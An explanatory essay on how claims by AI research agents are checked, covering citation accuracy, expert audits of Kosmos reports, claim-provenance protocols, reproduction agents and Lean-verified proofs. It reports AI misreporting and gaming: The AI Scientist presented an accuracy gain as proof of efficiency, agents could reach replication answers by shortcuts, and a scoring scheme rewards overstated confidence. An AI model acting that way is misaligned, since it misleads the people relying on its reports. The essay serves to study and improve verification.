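Software can estimate soundness by judging whether one text implies another, but a high score is weaker evidence than an expert's reading of the source.

### Links that do not support the claim

Rasheed and colleagues describe a failure by The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana. It set out to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. Its new method improved accuracy but needed 23% more computation and took 18% longer. The agent still claimed in its paper that it had improved training efficiency, and gave the accuracy results as evidence. A link from that claim to the experiment would have led to real code and a correct accuracy figure, but a gain in accuracy doesn't show that the agent met its goal of reducing computation.

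Citations to papers can fail in the same way. ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, planned correct syntheses but attributed the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across research agents in another evaluation that Rasheed and colleagues cite.

They attribute much of the problem to search tools that rank documents by similarity. A paper showing that a drug works and a paper showing that it doesn't are both similar to the sentence "the drug works". This explains why unsuitable sources turn up, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the model could read the retrieved text and detect that it contradicts the claim.

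Even a good link is of limited use if it leads to a huge file. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tested this by asking agents to audit 50 claims from each of three research systems, including Kosmos, and giving them each system's records. Auditors built on GPT-5.6 Sol missed some errors even when they had the trace. The paper concludes that a trace must also make the relevant evidence easy to find and to distinguish from similar material.

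### How accurate are Kosmos's reports?

Edison Scientific's Kosmos starts with a dataset and a research goal. In an average run, it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Every statement in its reports cites either a paper or a notebook (a file containing code and its results).

Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to mark each one as supported or refuted. The experts ran their own analysis to check statements about the data and looked for their own sources to check statements about the literature. They judged interpretations using the context in the report. The counts in this table are inferred from the published percentages.

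| Type of statement | Supported | Count | 95% Wilson interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 | 74% to 92% |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 | 64% to 92% |
| Interpretation | 57.9% | 11 of 19 | 36% to 77% |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 | 71% to 86% |

The intervals are probably too narrow, since statements from the same report can share a mistake. The gap between interpretations and the other types of statement is still large enough to take seriously. If anything, the score for interpretations is too high, because experts were instructed to assume the results behind them were correct.

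One refuted data statement reported a very strong correlation between a type of fat and the compound carnosine in mouse brains. The expert found that the agent had apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice, and that the real correlation was not significant. A reader who compared the report with the notebook's output would probably have missed the error, because it was in how the notebook handled the data.

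In one refuted interpretation, Kosmos presented a difference in the share of certain fats in mouse brain membranes as a mechanism for adapting to cold. The share was 31.0% in cooled mice and 30.0% in mice kept warm. Untreated mice fell in between and did not differ significantly from either group. The expert doubted that such a small change would matter. Mitchener and colleagues say that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

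At the overall rate, experts would refute about five of the 25 claims behind a typical discovery in a Kosmos report. The experts did not see the code or papers that Kosmos cited, so the test measured whether the statements were right, not whether that material supported them. The test dates from November 2025, and a system built on newer models may do better.

### What outsiders can inspect

Most research agents provide less evidence than Kosmos does. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, August 2026) surveyed what the developers of 24 systems had made public. Developers had released code for 83% of the systems, but they had released the random seeds or traces needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. They had reported a method for checking that a finding was new for the same share. Ding and colleagues call this the verification gap. The survey's two coders agreed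 less often about novelty checks than about released files, so the figure for novelty is less certain.

Nine of the systems ran a full research loop without human help, but in seven of them the check inside the loop was only a mechanical rerun. The survey found outside validation of the loop in only one system, which predates language-model agents.

Novelty is particularly easy to overstate. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction to a widely cited result in automated materials discovery. The compounds reported as novel were new only to the prediction software, and one of them had been in its training data. Finding these problems required searching the literature and the training data, because rerunning the experiment would not have revealed either one.

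### Keeping the evidence attached to the final wording

A claim can also lose its support after someone has checked it. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (Tiltack, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a person approves a claim, an edit then changes its meaning, and the published page leaves out a limitation. The evidence and the approval still refer to the old version, so the new claim looks better supported than it is, even though every document is genuine.

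Their protocol, published in September 2026 and called PAC-2026, requires six checks before publication:

- The evidence belongs to this exact version of the claim.
- So do the runs and files behind it.
- The record discloses what the producer measured and what it did not.
- A person has approved this exact version.
- The page that readers see matches what that person approved.
- Later corrections and challenges stay attached to the claim.

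Each of the six checks can pass, fail with a specific counterexample, or come out as unverifiable. A strong result on one check can't make up for a failure on another. If all six pass, the system issues a permit for one act of publication, and a material edit requires a new permit. "Independently challengeable" means that an outsider can reconstruct and dispute the basis for the claim without needing information that only the producer could supply, though the claim may still be false.

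PAC-2026 would preserve a bad approval as faithfully as a good one, which matters in practice because a checker can approve many unsupported answers. Tiltack and colleagues cite a separate study in which a working checker accepted 291 of 302 answers that human or other labels had marked as unsupported. A simpler check against the sources accepted only 41, but it also rejected more of the supported answers.

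### Agents that repeat published research

Agents can also check other people's findings. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) had language models reanalyse the data from 180 published studies. They produced no usable estimate for 11 studies. In the rest, they reached the same conclusion as the original study 80% of the time. Their effect size was within 0.05 of the original in only 24% of studies, measured in Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

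That may sound poor, but human researchers do no better. For a subset of the studies, people had also reanalysed the data:

| Result on the same subset | Language models | Human researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same conclusion as the original | 95% | 83% |
| Effect size within 0.05 | 40% | 28% |

Researchers can defend several ways of analysing most datasets, as Gao and Xiao's 150 agents showed, so a different effect size doesn't prove that the original was wrong. The models are therefore more useful for finding studies that deserve a closer look than for judging whether those studies are right.

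Rerunning the original code is more mechanical. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Kasirzadeh (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on 221 tasks from four disciplines. Some studies could not be reproduced because data were missing, so an agent that always reported success would have failed those tasks. Both agents reproduced a large share of the findings, and Claude Code did substantially better than Codex.

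Agents now score so high on CORE-Bench Hard, an older test of the same skill, that the test has little left to measure. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) shows why a correct answer may not mean that the agent reproduced anything. One task asked how many arguments about methods a study's defenders made after a replication contradicted it. An agent could find the number by counting rows in a data file, without running the paper's analysis. Earlier agents rarely got far enough to take such shortcuts, because many of them got stuck on incompatible software versions. Anyone who relies on an agent's replication should therefore check the commands it ran as well as the number it reports.

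An agent can also look for problems without running the code. *ReproRepo* (2026) gave agents 1,149 papers with their code and compared the agents' warnings with 7,553 obstacles that human users had reported. For most papers, the agents found at least some of the reported obstacles but had trouble pinpointing them in the code. A developer would therefore know what to look for but would still have to do some searching.

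### Agents that check each other's claims

When the manufacturer's agent sends a claim to the customer's agent, the two need a common format for the claim and its evidence. Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, proposes one with four types of claim, named after a term in classical Indian philosophy for the means of knowing something. The purchasing agent might use them as follows:

| Type | Example | How the receiving agent checks it |
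| --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement | The last delivery was nine days late | Fetch the ledger entry and compare the figures |
| Citation | The newspaper reported a strike | Fetch the article and confirm its hash and the quoted words |
| Inference | The risk is above 60%, so the firm should switch suppliers | Apply the stated rule to the stated premises |
| Analogy | This supplier resembles one that failed last year | Recompute the similarity score |

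The result of a check is "verified", "rejected" or "unverifiable". Checking a measurement or a citation needs no AI judgement, so two honest checkers with the same source will agree. Checking an inference may need a language model, and a second check can then give a different answer.

The protocol can mark a claim "verified" after a very weak check. If the sender of an analogy leaves out the similarity score, the check passes as long as the software can compute a score, however low. Kadaboina recommends that regulated companies reject analogies verified this way. The protocol also can't stop an agent from inventing a document, putting it on its own website and citing it accurately.

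*PCM* (2026) deals with part of this problem by accepting a claim as proven only if the supporting record comes from someone other than the agent making it. The purchasing agent's order, for example, would need a record from the second supplier. In a benchmark of false claims between agents, PCM classified as unproven all 72 claims that rested only on an agent's word. This seems the most useful rule in these proposals because the receiving agent doesn't have to judge how convincing the sender is.

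Dogah (2026), in *Traxia*, proposes a whole publishing system, in which agents sign their papers, review each other's work and stake their reputations on it. Each paper gets a score:

0.4 × stated confidence + 0.35 × replication record + 0.25 × completeness of the reasoning

All three parts of the score run from 0 to 1, and a paper that nobody has tried to replicate gets 0.5 for the second. The default weights can reward overconfidence. Suppose two papers both give complete reasoning. If one agent states 100% confidence in an untested result, its paper scores 0.825. If the other states 50% confidence and every attempt to replicate its result succeeds, its paper scores only 0.80. Dogah says that the weights still need adjusting and discusses how agents might pad their reasoning to raise the score, but overstating confidence looks easier.

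The evidence for these protocols mostly concerns whether their rules are consistent. In model checking, which appears twice in the table, software explores every state that a simplified model of the protocol can reach and checks for broken rules.

| Proposal | Tests so far |
| --- | --- |
| PAC-2026 (Tiltack and colleagues) | Model checking of 110,764 safe states, 76 deliberately unsafe set-ups, and 183 expected results that matched in-house |
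| Pramāṇa (Kadaboina) | Model checking of 38,563 states, 84 software tests, and a worked insurance example with simulated sources |
| *PCM* | Its own benchmark of false claims, with comparisons against existing protocols |
| Traxia (Dogah) | No results reported, and only a partial prototype |

These tests can catch a contradiction in a protocol's design, but they don't measure how often the protocol would stop a false claim in a real network of companies.

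Kadaboina also tested the alternative of asking other models whether work is correct. Three Claude models reviewed 100 correct and 100 faulty short programs and decided by majority vote. They caught 98% of the faulty programs but also rejected 27% of the correct ones. Some of those rejections were justified, because the programs contained bugs that the standard tests had missed. Replacing two of the Claude models with models from other companies raised the share of correct programs rejected to 47%, though the replacements also differed in ability. Adding reviewers does not easily solve the problem either, since models often make the same errors.

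### What the Lean kernel checks

Mathematics avoids most of these difficulties because anyone can repeat the whole check. Lean is a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to follow. Its kernel, a relatively small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, earlier theorems and a few basic axioms. Ding and colleagues put such software at the top of their ranking of ways to verify an agent's work, and a model's own opinion at the bottom.

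To check an AI proof, an outsider would:

1. download the proof, with the same versions of Lean and its libraries;
2. run Lean, so that the kernel checks every step;
3. list the axioms that the theorem depends on, which reveals any step the author left unproved or simply assumed;
4. read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses.

The first three steps are routine and don't require the model that wrote the proof, its random seed or the chip it ran on. The kernel works with exact symbols, so the order of addition doesn't matter. The outsider doesn't need to know whether a person or a model wrote the proof, and the proof would be just as valid if a model had found it by luck after a million failures.

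The fourth step needs a person who knows the subject, because the kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches what the author meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but writes a definition of "prime" that includes every odd number. The theorem is then trivial to prove, and the kernel will accept the proof. Real mistakes are usually subtler. In Lean, for instance, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a formula that looks right on paper can mean something different in Lean.

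### Did OpenAI prove the theorem it announced?

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes, among other things, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that the theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave this and two other results to teams of outside experts, which it called shepherds. Their job was to understand and verify the proofs, explain them in writing for human readers, check the credit given to earlier work and decide how to release the material.

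The physicist David Gross chaired the five-person Yang–Mills committee. On 3 November, the committee said it was checking whether the definitions and statements in Lean matched those that physicists and mathematicians normally use, and whether they matched the informal version of the proof.

*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reported on 25 November that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The kernel had accepted the proof, but the theorem proved slightly less than OpenAI had announced. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. The claim was therefore right, but experts were needed to find what the formal statement was missing.

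This step is harder for some theorems than for others. A statement about prime numbers can use definitions that mathematicians have long agreed on, but for a statement about a quantum field theory, defining the theory is a large part of the problem.

Douglas and colleagues also found that the proof did not properly credit the earlier work it relies on. Lean can't detect this because it checks whether each step is valid, not where the idea came from. A record of the agent's run might list the papers the agent looked up, but not what the model learned from papers in training.

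The committee had controversially held back the material while checking it. It argued that a short, fixed delay lets experts publish a result together with an account of what it does and does not establish. It also accepted that physicists as a whole should set such a policy. Meanwhile, it released everything else it had received from OpenAI, marking each item as unassessed and listing the problems it already knew of.

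### Checked proofs that people do not yet understand

The Unique Games Conjecture concerns problems such as finding the best schedule or the best way to divide a network. It implies that for many of them, getting even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard method does is about as hard as finding the best answer itself. OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026 as one of 372 mathematical results. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof came with a Lean certificate, but that people had only just begun racing to understand the 372 proofs and had understood almost none of them.

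Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for many years. She told Aaronson that OpenAI's paper felt like "something written by someone who's on psychedelics". She found much of it unclear, and it mentioned a lot of earlier work with little discussion. Specialists who wanted to learn from the proof had to work out for themselves what its main ideas were and which parts were new. Assigning credit was also complicated. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists had hurried to publish a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

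Some proofs are too long for anyone to read. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge obtained with Anthropic's models in November, has 17.4 million lines of Lean. A person would need about 200 days to read it at one line a second, day and night.

Nobody has to read those lines to know that the theorem is true, but mathematicians read proofs for other reasons, such as finding out which assumptions matter and whether the method will solve other problems. An interpretation of an agent's decision similarly has to account for what the agent would do with different inputs. Lean can help a little with finding which assumptions matter, because a mathematician can delete one and see which steps fail. But a failed step shows only that this proof needs the assumption,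 and the theorem might still hold without it.

A second proof of the same result can also help. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP and VNP are different, a conjecture from the 1970s about how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain formulas. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that for an n × n table of numbers, Anthropic's lower bound grows like exp(log^(4/3) n) and OpenAI's like exp(log^(5/4) n), up to constants in the exponent. Both grow faster than any power of n, which is enough to settle the conjecture, but Anthropic's is stronger. Comparing the proofs may help mathematicians find the idea both rely on and see what limits each bound.
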